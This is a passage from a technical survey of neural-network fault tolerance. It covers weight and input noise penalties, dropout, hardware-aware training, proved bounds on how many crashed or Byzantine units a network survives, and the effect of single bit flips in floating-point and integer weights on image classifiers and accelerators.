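Bishop also explained more carefully why the second-derivative term can be dropped. With noisy data, $y-t$ does not go to zero for individual examples, because examples with the same input may have different targets. But a sufficiently flexible network learns the average target for each input, so the errors above and below that average cancel. The remainder is of order $\eta^4$, negligible for small noise. The same reasoning applies to weight noise, since the second derivative depends on the input and the weights but not on the individual target.

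A single linear unit, $y = \sum_i w_ix_i$, makes it easy to compare the different kinds of noise. Its second derivatives are zero, so the following penalties are exact:

| Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ | Expected addition to $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$ |
|---|---|
| Additive, on the inputs | $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ |
| Multiplicative, on the weights | $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$ |
| Additive, on the weights | $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$ |

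If every input is +1 or −1, the first two penalties are identical. In a larger network they differ, partly because noise on an input disturbs the signals through all its connections together, while weight noise disturbs each connection separately. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An compared the two kinds of noise by simulation. Input noise improved performance on new examples in both a regression and a classification task, but weight noise helped only in the classification task.

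### Measuring the sensitivity directly

A designer can also calculate the penalty instead of producing it with random noise. Bernier, Ortega and colleagues (1999), in *An Accurate Measure for Multilayer Perceptron Tolerance to Weight Deviations*, developed Choi and Choi's approach into a measure called mean square sensitivity, which predicts how much a network's mean squared error will rise when its weights deviate from their intended values. For small, independent, proportional deviations, the rise is approximately

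$$\sigma^2\left\langle\sum_i w_i^2\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the examples. This is twice Murray and Edwards's penalty, only because the mean squared error lacks the factor of ½.

For a network whose average in brackets is 4, weight errors of 5% would raise the mean squared error by 0.01. If the application could tolerate a rise of only 0.0025, the chip would have to store the weights to within about 2.5%. The designer could also train several networks and choose the one with the lowest sensitivity. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (2000), by the same group, extended the approach to disturbances in the inputs. In *Obtaining Fault Tolerant Multilayer Perceptrons Using an Explicit Regularization* (2000), Bernier and colleagues added the predicted rise in error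 to the backpropagation rule, so that training reduces it directly.

Weight decay is a cruder penalty that adds a multiple of $\sum_i w_i^2$ to the training error and ignores the derivatives. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, modified backpropagation to penalize large weights and found that this improved fault tolerance. They also developed an algorithm that deletes hidden units that do not contribute to fault tolerance and adds others that do.

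Sum's analysis of radial basis function networks explains why weight decay works. Multiplicative noise raises the mean squared error of these networks by $\sigma^2\sum_i g_iw_i^2$, where $g_i$ is the average squared output of hidden unit $i$. If all the units are equally active, this term is exactly the weight decay penalty. Otherwise, weight decay shrinks the weights of rarely active units too much and those of highly active units too little.

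### Why noisy training can miss the penalty

The formulas above give the expected error of a network with noisy weights. Ho, Leung and Sum (2008), in *On Weight-Noise-Injection Training*, showed that training a radial basis function network with noise does not automatically minimize this error, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

Consider a network whose output is linear in the weights being trained, $y = \sum_i w_ih_i$, such as a radial basis function network with fixed centers and widths. Add independent noise $b_i$ with mean zero to each weight. For one example, the gradient that training uses to adjust weight $j$, and the average of that gradient over the noise, are

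$$\text{noisy gradient:}\quad \Big(\sum_i (w_i+b_i)h_i - t\Big)h_j$$

$$\text{average:}\quad \Big(\sum_i w_ih_i - t\Big)h_j.$$

The noisy gradient is, on average, equal to the gradient without noise. Individual training steps become more erratic, but in the long run they lead to the same weights as ordinary training.

In a linear unit, the extra error from additive noise does not depend on the weights, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The weights that minimize the ordinary error therefore also minimize the error under noise.

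With multiplicative noise, better weights do exist, but the usual procedure does not look for them. The noisy weight is $w_j(1+\delta_j)$, so changing $w_j$ slightly changes the noisy weight by $1+\delta_j$ times as much. The correct gradient must include this factor, and its average is then

$$(y-t)h_j + \sigma^2w_jh_j^2,$$

where $y$ is the output without noise. The second part is the gradient of Murray and Edwards's penalty. If the algorithm calculates the gradient at the noisy weight and leaves out the factor $1+\delta_j$, the penalty disappears. Ho, Leung and Sum (2010), in *Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms*, confirmed that training radial basis function networks with additive or multiplicative weight noise minimizes only the ordinary mean squared error and cannot improve their fault tolerance.

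Noisy training without the factor therefore does not favor ten weights of 1 over one weight of 10, even though multiplicative noise does less damage to the ten weights.

Multilayer perceptrons are different because training can also change the signals from the hidden units. Additive noise on the output weights adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j h_j^2$ to the expected error, and training can reduce this term by making the hidden signals smaller. *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) confirmed that training a perceptron with additive noise minimizes its expected error under that noise. Training with multiplicative noise minimizes a function other than the expected error. *A Limitation of Gradient Descent Learning* (2020) generalized this distinction and supported it with simulations on a simple regression problem and handwritten digit recognition.

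Despite this objection, Murray and Edwards's method produced measured improvements in their perceptrons. But their penalty may not fully explain those improvements, because noisy training without the factor $1+\delta_j$ follows only part of the penalty's gradient. It still favors weights for which the output's derivatives are small, but it does not directly push the weights themselves to shrink. Han, Feng and colleagues responded to the 2010 result with a new training algorithm for networks with multiplicative noise, in *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise*.

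Switching units off avoids this problem. A disabled unit adds nothing to the output, and its outgoing weights are not updated for that example, so the random factor of 0 or 1 affects both the error and the gradient. Ho and colleagues found that random loss of units or connections adds a penalty even in radial basis function networks, which is consistent with the large gains Segee found.

### Dropout

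Sequin and Clay's procedure closely resembles dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced in 2012 and became a standard technique in deep learning. Dropout also switches off a random selection of units for each training example. It is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. According to Murray and Edwards, Sequin and Clay had noticed that their networks generalized better but did not pursue the finding.

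The two methods also differ after training, when dropout scales the weights or signals to correct for the larger number of active units. In the earlier example, 100 units that each contribute 1/80 produce an output of 1.25. Multiplying each contribution by 0.8, the fraction of units active during training, brings the output back to 1. This makes the fault-free network accurate again, but losing a unit now puts the output 1% below the correct value instead of bringing it closer.

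This correction makes sense if the device will normally have all its units, but the uncorrected weights are better if it will lose 20% of them. *Regularization Effect of Random Node Fault/Noise on Gradient Descent Learning Algorithm* (2021) proved that training a perceptron with random unit faults minimizes its expected error under those same faults, but this result applies only to the uncorrected network.

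Developers also usually choose the dropout rate for accuracy on new examples, without considering how often the hardware fails. A network trained with dropout will probably tolerate the random loss of a few hidden units fairly well. But dropout gives no reason to expect the network to tolerate an output unit's failure or a unit stuck at its maximum output, a fault that never occurs during training.

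### Training for a particular chip

Hardware-aware training applies the same idea with a more realistic model of the faults. An important use is analog in-memory computing, where an array of devices such as memristors both stores the weights and multiplies the signals by them. Engineers usually train the network in software and then program the weights into the chip, which introduces small errors.

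*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes a way to train a network to tolerate the errors that occur when its weights are programmed onto a chip. For each small batch of training examples, the method draws new weight noise from the expected distribution of these errors. It computes the outputs and gradients with the noisy weights but applies the updates to a clean copy. Increasing the noise linearly over several passes through the examples improved the training.

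An earlier method used noisy weights to compute the outputs and clean weights to compute the gradients. Suppose that, in a perceptron with a linear output unit, hidden unit $j$ sends a signal $h_j$ through an output weight $v_j$ with additive noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the outputs and gradients are both computed with noisy weights, the average gradient with respect to $h_j$ is $(y-t)v_j + \sigma^2h_j$. Computing the gradients with clean weights removes the second term, so training no longer penalizes large hidden signals, which magnify the noise.

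Matching the noise used in training to the chip's noise is harder if the chip's noise changes during use. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) addresses this problem for analog hardware with unstable computations.

Digital chips need protection from flipped bits. To protect networks in spacecraft and other high-radiation environments, Ma and Bloom (2026) combined fault-aware training with a repair method in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. Their networks store each weight as an 8-bit integer and predict numerical values rather than classes.

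Their training error includes the squared differences between the undamaged network's prediction and its predictions under three kinds of damage: a block of neighboring inputs set to zero, a block of neighboring weights set to zero in each layer, and a block of weights with reversed signs. A further penalty applies if the largest weight leading into a unit is much bigger than the average one. Like Murray and Edwards's penalty, it favors ten weights of 1 over one weight of 10.

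Another penalty prepares the network for repair by pushing each layer's weights and internal signals towards combinations of at most 32 fixed wave patterns. If a weight later fits these patterns badly compared with its neighbors, the program treats it as damaged and estimates a replacement from the others. The device needs no spare copy of the weights, although the method still assumes that an intact copy is available for occasional reloading.

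Ma and Bloom measured how much longer a network could run before its weights needed reloading. They simulated radiation strikes on six regression tasks and compared their method with a standard error-correcting code, which can correct one flipped bit in each block of memory and detect two:

| Rise in RMS error allowed before reloading | Median gain, training and repair | Median gain, error-correcting code |
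|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.04 times as long | 1.62 times as long |
| 50% | 1.96 times as long | 1.07 times as long |

The code probably did worse partly because of the kind of damage they simulated, in which about a third of the strikes flipped several neighboring bits at once. To separate the effect of the repair from that of training, they switched only the repair on or off in networks that had already received fault-aware training. The repair reduced the remaining excess error by about 23%.

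The faults used in training deliberately differed from those in the tests, which flipped individual bits in the stored integers. Ma and Bloom found that this mismatch changed performance by only 3.3%, so training these networks did not require an exact model of the radiation damage.

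## Proved limits on how many neurons can fail, 2017 to 2026

Training against faults usually makes a network more tolerant, but an engineer still does not know how many failures the network is certain to survive. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui took up this question in *When Neurons Fail* (2017). They came from distributed computing, the study of how groups of machines keep working when some of them break down, and they treated each unit of a neural network as a separate machine that can fail independently of the others. Some hardware is built this way. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025) describes a network that runs every unit on its own microcomputer, so unplugging one board removes exactly one unit.

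El Mhamdi and Guerraoui considered two kinds of failure. A crashed unit sends nothing, so the next layer receives zero from it, while a Byzantine unit sends arbitrary values. They studied operational fault tolerance, meaning that nobody retrains the network after the failures.

They pointed out that a network with the fewest units that can do a job cannot lose any of them, since otherwise a smaller network would be enough. Tolerance therefore requires surplus units. The minimum number of units for a task is usually unknown, so they measured the surplus in accuracy instead. If the application accepts errors of up to $\epsilon$ and the healthy network's error never exceeds $\epsilon'$, the spare accuracy is $\epsilon-\epsilon'$.

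### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer whose units send values between 0 and 1. The output is $\sum_i w_iy_i$, where $y_i$ is the value from hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ is its outgoing weight. If $f$ units crash, the output loses their contributions. Ignoring signs, no contribution is larger than the largest outgoing weight $w_{\max}$, so the output changes by at most $f\,w_{\max}$. The network stays within the allowed error if

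$$f\,w_{\max}\le\epsilon-\epsilon'.$$

Suppose the application accepts errors of up to 0.15 and the healthy network's error never exceeds 0.05, so the spare accuracy is 0.1. If the largest weight is 0.01, any ten units can crash and the error will still be at most 0.15 for every input.

Clay and Sequin had already used the same arithmetic for a single fault. The result depends strongly on the weights, as two of Segee's networks show. One of his perceptrons must have had an outgoing weight of at least 2.8, so with a spare accuracy of 0.1 the bound allows no crashes. With the same spare accuracy, the bound allows one crash in his network of 100 units with narrow, bump-shaped responses, where the largest weight was about 0.09.

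El Mhamdi and Guerraoui called the bound tight, meaning that in some networks one crash more than the bound allows causes a failure. For this to happen, the units that crash must all have the largest weight, with the same sign, and be sending values close to 1. The healthy network's error on that input must also already be at its maximum, in the same direction as the error the crashes add. Most networks probably have no such input and will survive more crashes than the bound guarantees.

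The bound's main advantage is that it requires only the weights. In a follow-up, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) imagined a satellite chip with 150 units that might lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about $2\times10^{40}$ ways to lose 50 of the 150, and a complete test would have to try each of them on every possible input.

The bound can also save time in a network with no faults, because a unit can treat slow senders as if they had crashed. If the hidden layer in the example has 100 units, the output unit can compute its answer as soon as it has received values from 90 of them.

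### Splitting units into copies

Splitting units, as Segee suggested, raises the number of tolerated crashes. If $k$ copies share each hidden unit's outgoing weight equally, the largest weight falls to $w_{\max}/k$, so the network tolerates $k$ times as many crashes, but it also has $k$ times as many units that can crash. The tolerated fraction stays the same:

| | 100 units | Each split into ten |
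|---|---|---|
| Largest outgoing weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Crashes tolerated | 10 | 100 |
| Fraction tolerated | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of more crashes than that, if each unit fails with probability 5% | 1.1% | less than one in a billion |
| The same, if each unit fails with probability 15% | 90% | over 99.99% |

Splitting is still very useful if units fail independently and the failure rate is below the tolerated fraction, because the share of failed units in a large group is nearly always close to the failure rate. If the failure rate is above that fraction, splitting makes matters slightly worse.

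El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also stated that for any fixed number of crashes, some network can tolerate them with arbitrarily little spare accuracy. Their proof only enlarges the layers, which by itself raises the bound for deep networks instead of lowering it. Dividing the weights among copies fills this gap in the proof.

### Units that send wrong values

No network can tolerate even one Byzantine failure if a unit can send any value. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.01 can shift the output by 10 if it sends 1,000. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assumed that no connection can carry a value larger than some limit $C$, and supported this with evidence that biological connections have limited capacity. In an analog chip, the supply voltage sets a similar limit.

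Their formula assumes that each Byzantine unit can change the output by at most $C$ times its weight, which is too low. The proof uses the value that the faulty unit sends, when it should use the difference between that value and the correct one. A unit that should send 1 but sends $-C$ is off by $C+1$. With $C=1$, a spare accuracy of 0.1 and weights of 0.01, the network is guaranteed to survive five Byzantine units, not the ten that the formula gives. The result for crashes is unaffected, because a crashed unit's signal is off by at most 1.

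### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, an error also passes through the layers after the fault. Suppose a unit crashes in the next-to-last hidden layer. The sum in each unit of the last hidden layer changes by at most the largest weight between the two layers. The activation function multiplies this change by at most its Lipschitz constant $K$. The output unit then adds the errors from the units in the last hidden layer, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight.

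Repeating this argument for every layer gives El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound on the change in the output:

$$C\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\,K^{L-l}\,w^{(L+1)}\prod_{m=l+1}^{L}(N_m-f_m)\,w^{(m)}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Layer $m$ has $N_m$ units, of which $f_m$ have failed, and $w^{(m)}$ is the size of the largest weight leading into it. The largest weight leading into the output unit is $w^{(L+1)}$. $C$ is 1 for crashes and should be the limit on the signal plus 1 for Byzantine units. The network is safe if the expression is below its spare accuracy.

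The same method covers lost weights. Losing a weight $w$ changes one unit's sum by at most $w$, and therefore that unit's output by at most $Kw$.

Each layer that the error passes through multiplies the bound by about $KNw$. Take a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, weights of up to 0.4 between the hidden layers and weights of up to 0.01 into the output. With the standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, $K$ is 0.25, so the factor per layer is $0.25\times100\times0.4=10$:

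| Layer of the crashed unit | Largest possible change in the output, according to the bound |
|---|---|
| Tenth (last) | 0.01 |
| Ninth | 0.1 |
| Eighth | 1 |
| First | 10,000,000 |

The last figure is far too large. The output is a weighted sum of 100 values between 0 and 1, with each weight at most 0.01, so faults in the earlier layers cannot change it by more than 1.

The bound becomes this loose because it assumes that all weights have the largest size, all units are on the steepest part of their curve and all errors add up in the same direction. If the weights between the hidden layers are drawn uniformly at random between −0.4 and 0.4, the errors in a sum mostly cancel, as in the calculations from around 1990. With each layer, a typical error then shrinks by about 40%, even with every unit on the steepest part of its curve, while the bound grows tenfold.

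El Mhamdi and Guerraoui recommended a small $K$ and small weights, but warned that a network with less steep activation functions may take longer to train and need more units. Lowering $K$ alone may achieve little, because training could undo the change. Halving the steepness of the activation function and doubling the incoming weights and biases leaves both the network's behavior and the bound unchanged.

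### Average weights instead of the largest

El Mhamdi and colleagues tried to make the bound less pessimistic by replacing the largest weight in each layer with the average size of the weights. The new bound correctly limits the average error over randomly chosen crashes in networks with one hidden layer, but it can be wrong for networks with more layers, because the proof multiplies the averages as if the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights were unrelated.

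One counterexample has a second hidden layer of ten rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so $K=1$. One of the ten units has incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other nine have only zero weights. If a first-layer unit that was sending 1 crashes, the output falls by 1. The average weight is 0.1 in both layers, so the formula limits the change to $10\times0.1\times0.1=0.1$. For deep networks, the formula is therefore an estimate rather than a guarantee, and it is too low if important units tend to have large weights on both sides.

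The tests on handwritten digits included networks with a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs, where this problem does not arise. The measured errors stayed below the estimate. Dropout during training made the networks more tolerant. Networks trained with it could lose three units and keep their average error below 0.15, but the network trained without it could not. Measuring the effect of up to five crashes took about two months of computing, because it required roughly $10^{11}$ runs.

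El Mhamdi and colleagues also generated random networks with four layers of four units. In the ReLU networks, the most damaging crashes caused about a hundred times as much error on the worst input as on an average one. A guarantee for every input can therefore be far too strict for an engineer who only needs good average performance.

### A guarantee for random crashes

In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) accepted a weaker guarantee. They assumed that each unit crashes independently with probability $p$, and required the probability that the network's loss (the error measure used in training) rises by $\epsilon$ or more to be at most $\delta$.

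They first proved that calculating the average output error is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. The proof uses one of these problems, finding a group of numbers in a list that add up to zero. Suppose a network receives the numbers 3, 7, −5 and 2 and outputs 1 if the surviving inputs add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. If only the 7 is lost, the rest add up to zero, so the network outputs 1. Apart from the case where every input is lost, whose probability is easy to calculate, the average output is above zero only if the list contains such a group. A method that could always calculate the average would therefore also solve the original problem.

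This matters less in practice because the proof multiplies the output by an enormous number to show that even a fixed absolute error is hard to achieve. Ten thousand random trials estimate the average output to within about 0.005 if the output stays between 0 and 1. But random trials cannot reliably find a rare, disastrous combination of failures, and the theorem is a reason to think that no general shortcut will either.

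El-Mhamdi and colleagues avoided the hard cases by assuming that layers are wide and crashes are rare, with a crash probability $p$ around $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$. They also assumed that as a layer gets wider, neighboring units compute increasingly similar things, as neighboring pixels become more alike when a photograph's resolution increases. In the limit, the layer becomes a continuous function. Each unit's influence on the output then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the layer's width.

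Under these assumptions, a crash is a small disturbance and a Taylor expansion works. Let $a_i=y_i\,\partial Y/\partial y_i$ be the approximate contribution of unit $i$ to the output $Y$. For crashes in one layer,

$$\text{mean change}\approx-p\sum_i a_i,\qquad \text{variance}\approx p\sum_i a_i^2.$$

The variance contains the same kind of sum of squares as Murray and Edwards's penalty, so it is also smaller when the output is spread over more units. If 1,000 units each contribute 0.001 to an output of 1, and each fails with probability $p=0.001$, the output falls by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If one unit contributes everything, the average fall is the same but the standard deviation is 0.032.

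Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance to limit the chance that any random quantity falls far from its mean. For the 1,000 equal units, the chance that the output falls by 0.01 or more is at most 1.2%. The true chance is about one in ten million, far below this bound.

The expansion also suggests why trained networks can seem inherently fault tolerant. On average, random crashes have the same first-order effect as shrinking the weights that carry the signals by a fraction $p$. Training ends where small changes in the weights no longer affect the average loss, so the average effect of the crashes is close to zero. This explanation holds only if every unit's contribution is small. If a single unit contributes 3 to an output that was exactly right, its crash causes a squared error of 9, and the average squared error rises by $9p$.

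### Tests of the assumptions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assumed layers of at least about 100 units, but in a footnote they restricted their guarantee to widths between $1/p$ and $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a unit crashes. If one unit in 10,000 crashes, the guarantee requires at least 10,000 units in each layer.

Ordinary training did not produce the continuity they needed either. They trained networks with first hidden layers of 50 to a few thousand units on handwritten digits. As the layer grew, each unit's influence fell too slowly for the theorem to apply. A penalty on differences between neighboring units corrected this, but accuracy dropped from 98% to 90%, so the networks made about five times as many mistakes even with no units crashed. Clothing images gave similar results, while networks that predicted Boston house prices met the condition without the penalty.

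In one run of their design algorithm, the first network already met the fault-tolerance target in simulation, but they could not prove it because the network was not continuous enough. Making the network more continuous initially raised its measured failure rate, which fell again only after the algorithm added more units.

The variance formula worked better for comparing networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained digit classifiers of about 100 units with ten different dropout rates, on the reasonable assumption that more dropout meant more tolerance. The formula put 3.6% of the pairs of networks in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing and 31.7% for a variance estimate based on the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a disturbance.

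El-Mhamdi and colleagues also compared three large image classifiers on a single image, with 1% of the units crashing in every layer. The typical error, calculated from the output variance, was about 0.0001 for VGG16 and VGG19, which have very wide layers, and 0.01 for the much narrower MobileNet. This fits the prediction that width helps, but MobileNet also has about four times as many layers. All three networks use ReLUs, and the researchers acknowledged that their Taylor approximation fails for ReLUs. The comparison is evidence about the formula's usefulness, but it does not prove that these networks are safe.

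To reach very low failure probabilities, they proposed running $R$ copies of a network and taking the median output. If each copy fails with probability below 1/3, the chance that the median fails shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. For a target failure probability of one in 100,000, their algorithm gave 20 copies of a network with 500 hidden units. However, their formula for the number of copies uses $(1/3)^{R/2}$ as an upper bound on the median's failure probability, which leaves out the many ways to choose which half of the copies fails. If each copy failed a third of the time, the median of 20 copies would fail several percent of the time, and reaching the target would take about 150 copies. The tested network met its target in simulation, presumably because its copies failed much less than a third of the time.

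### Networks designed to correct their own errors

More recent proofs mostly concern networks designed for reliability rather than ordinary trained ones. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022), Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues returned to von Neumann's question of whether unreliable parts can carry out a computation of any length with arbitrarily few errors.

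For units that sometimes output zero, their method resembles his. They replace each ReLU with several copies, group the copies' outputs in threes and pass on the median of each group. Computing a median takes four more ReLUs, which can also fail. Repeating the construction on its own output reduces the error further, but each repetition multiplies the number of units by roughly twenty. In simulations, the method worked as long as each unit failed less than about 3.72% of the time.

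Splitting units into copies only makes each error smaller, and the remaining errors can still build up from layer to layer. Medians overcome this main weakness by removing most errors at every stage, before the next layer.

Taking medians is not enough if every unit also adds a little random noise to its output, because then no copy is exactly right. Combining $N$ copies reduces the noise only by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, so making it 100 times smaller takes around 10,000 copies. Zlokapa and colleagues solved this with a code modeled on grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their location. The code represents a number by its position within several repeating cycles of different lengths, like a time shown on several clocks that run at different speeds. Only certain numbers are allowed, so before the next step the network can replace the noisy readings with the allowed number that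 fits them best.

With this code and a correction for failed connections, they proved that a network of faulty units can carry out any logical computation reliably if both the noise and the failure rate are below certain thresholds. The number of units needed grows slightly faster than the length of the computation. They estimated that a network using ten cycles and 3,000 copies could tolerate connections that fail 70% of the time, compared with a failure rate of about 50% in the brain. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) compares this result with von Neumann's threshold and the similar thresholds for quantum computers.

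These thresholds do not apply to an ordinary trained network, which has no stages that restore a clean value. They also do not show how many units such a network can lose, because the construction starts from a known logical computation and adds redundancy to it.

Lynch (2024), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, calculated how reliably another kind of designed network recognizes concepts built from simpler ones. Several units represent each concept, and the probability of correct recognition depends on the number of units and how often they fail. *Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a way to simplify such proofs. The first step is to prove that a small network of perfectly reliable units works, and the second is to show that a larger network with redundant, failing units behaves the same way. Its model covers only units and connections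 that are dead from the start, so units that fail during a computation or send wrong values would need further proofs.

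## Bit flips in deep networks, 2017 to 2026

The proofs in the previous section depend on a limit on how much one fault can change a value. In a digital chip, the number format sets that limit. For 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format for training deep networks in the 2010s, it is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. One flipped bit can therefore do far more damage than any fault that researchers simulated in the 1990s.

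### What one flip does to a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. It has one bit for the sign, eight bits for an exponent $e$ and 23 bits for a fraction that determines $m$, a number from 1 up to 2. Its value is $\pm m\times2^{e-127}$. The weight 0.5 equals $1\times2^{-1}$, so its exponent bits hold the number 126, or 01111110 in binary. A single flip changes the weight as follows:

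| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | $1.7\times10^{38}$ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | $2.7\times10^{-20}$ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Nearly all the weights in a trained network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 typically multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. The next few exponent bits are usually already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight, often to almost zero, which is much like losing the weight, as in the older studies.

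A bit flip can't enlarge an 8-bit integer weight this much. The chip stores a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a step size shared by the whole layer. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, the step is about 0.004 and a weight of 0.1 is stored as 25. The highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 25 into −103, which represents −0.41. The worst flip moves a weight by half the full range, or about the size of the layer's largest weight, which is comparable to the saturated weights in the older studies.

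Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the average effect of random flips. If each bit of a $B$-bit integer flips independently with a small probability $p$, the expected squared error in the weight, measured in steps, is about

$$p\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}.$$

For eight bits this is $21{,}845p$, and the highest bit contributes $16{,}384p$, or three quarters of it. For integers, the expected error depends mainly on the range they cover, not the number of bits. With a fixed step size, the error roughly quadruples with each added bit. But a 4-bit weight that has to cover the same range as an 8-bit one needs steps 16 times as large, which makes the two expected errors almost equal.

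### Faults in accelerators

Hardware faults became a pressing safety question when companies began to put deep networks into self-driving cars. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues simulated transient faults in accelerators, which are chips with large arrays of circuits that multiply and add. They tested four image classifiers for silent data corruption, which means wrong results without a crash or error message. In one of their examples, a fault makes the network mistake a truck for a bird, so a car might not brake.

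Only flips in the high-order bits corrupted the results, and number formats with a wider range were more vulnerable. Choosing a format with just enough range and precision could lower the failure rate by more than a factor of ten.

The location of the fault also mattered. Arithmetic circuits use a wrong value only once, but accelerators also keep weights and signals in small buffers for reuse, and a fault there spreads to many calculations. In Eyeriss, an accelerator that relies heavily on such reuse, faults in some buffers could raise the overall failure rate more than a hundredfold.

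According to Li and colleagues, the safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, requires fewer than 10 failures of this kind per billion hours for the whole chip. At 10 failures per billion hours, a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would average one failure every 100 days. Li and colleagues project that an unprotected Eyeriss accelerator could exceed the limit by orders of magnitude, even though it is only one part of the chip.

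### Which layers and networks tolerate faults

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the older fault models to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so one faulty weight causes errors across the whole image. The researchers set half of the weights in one layer to zero at random and counted how often the correct label was among the network's five best guesses:

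| Layer that lost half its weights | Correct label among the top five |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1% |
| First convolutional layer | 26.9% |
| Second convolutional layer | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer | at least 70.8% |

Removing 80% of the weights in the first two fully connected layers lowered performance by less than 5%. Dropout had trained these layers to work with some units missing. Removing whole units almost always did more damage than removing the same share of weights at random, as in Piuri's much smaller networks. In the later convolutional layers, adding random noise about as large as the weights themselves lowered performance by less than 6%.

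These results are good evidence of graceful degradation in the later layers. But they are averages over random faults, and both lost weights and moderate noise are much milder than a flip in a high exponent bit.

In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) injected bit flips into six networks for recognizing images or speech. They stored each weight as a 16-bit fixed-point number, with 3 bits before the binary point and 13 after it. Accuracy stayed the same at low error rates but eventually collapsed as the rate rose. The highest rate that did not reduce accuracy was 4 flips per billion bits for VGG16, a large image classifier, and 6 per million for a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits.

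Most of this 1,500-fold difference comes from network size. VGG16's weights take up about 2.2 billion bits, so its limit is roughly nine flips in the entire network. The digit network's weights take up about 9.6 million bits, so its limit is about 58 flips. Per flip, VGG16 was only about seven times as sensitive.

Narrowing the range of the weights' number format also helped. One digit classifier became ten times as tolerant when its weights had 2 bits before the binary point and 6 after it. The error rate that a layer could tolerate without harm differed by a factor of up to 2,781 between layers of the same network.

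Reagen and colleagues also found that a few especially harmful fault patterns can greatly raise the average error rate. When they flipped one bit in a thousand in the small convolutional network, its error rate over 100 random patterns had a mean of 12.2% and a median of 6.8%. They compared their simulator with a real chip whose memory made errors at low voltage, and the predicted classification errors were within 12% of the measured ones on average.

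### Single flips in 19 image classifiers

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how much damage a single bit flip could do. In eight small networks for handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every 32-bit weight, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. In eleven larger image classifiers, they flipped only the exponent bits and measured accuracy on a sample of images. For the five largest of these, they tested only the highest exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy.

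In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Some single flips reduced accuracy by more than 90%.

The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because vulnerability depends largely on a weight's sign. Most of the networks used ReLUs, which output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative. A huge positive weight can therefore produce a signal large enough to drown out the others in later layers, while a huge negative weight usually just makes the unit output zero. The remaining network used an activation function that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable.

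Hong and colleagues compared 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 bit flips in five networks, and every damaging flip was from 0 to 1. Flipping a 1 to a 0 in the exponent only makes a weight smaller, and most weights were already small.

Doubling a network's width roughly quadrupled its number of weights and left the vulnerable share almost unchanged, so the number of vulnerable weights also roughly quadrupled. Dropout barely helped, even combined with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Both tend to keep weights small, but a weight of 0.001 still becomes enormous when a flip multiplies it by $2^{128}$.

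InceptionV3 had one of the lowest shares, 40.8%, partly because it contained idle weights in extra classifiers that it needed only during training. Without those classifiers, the share rose to 46.5%.

A flip in a randomly chosen bit is much less dangerous, because only one bit in 32 is the highest exponent bit. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimated that a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of lowering accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. At that rate, 100 random flips have about a 73% chance of including at least one that does this much damage.

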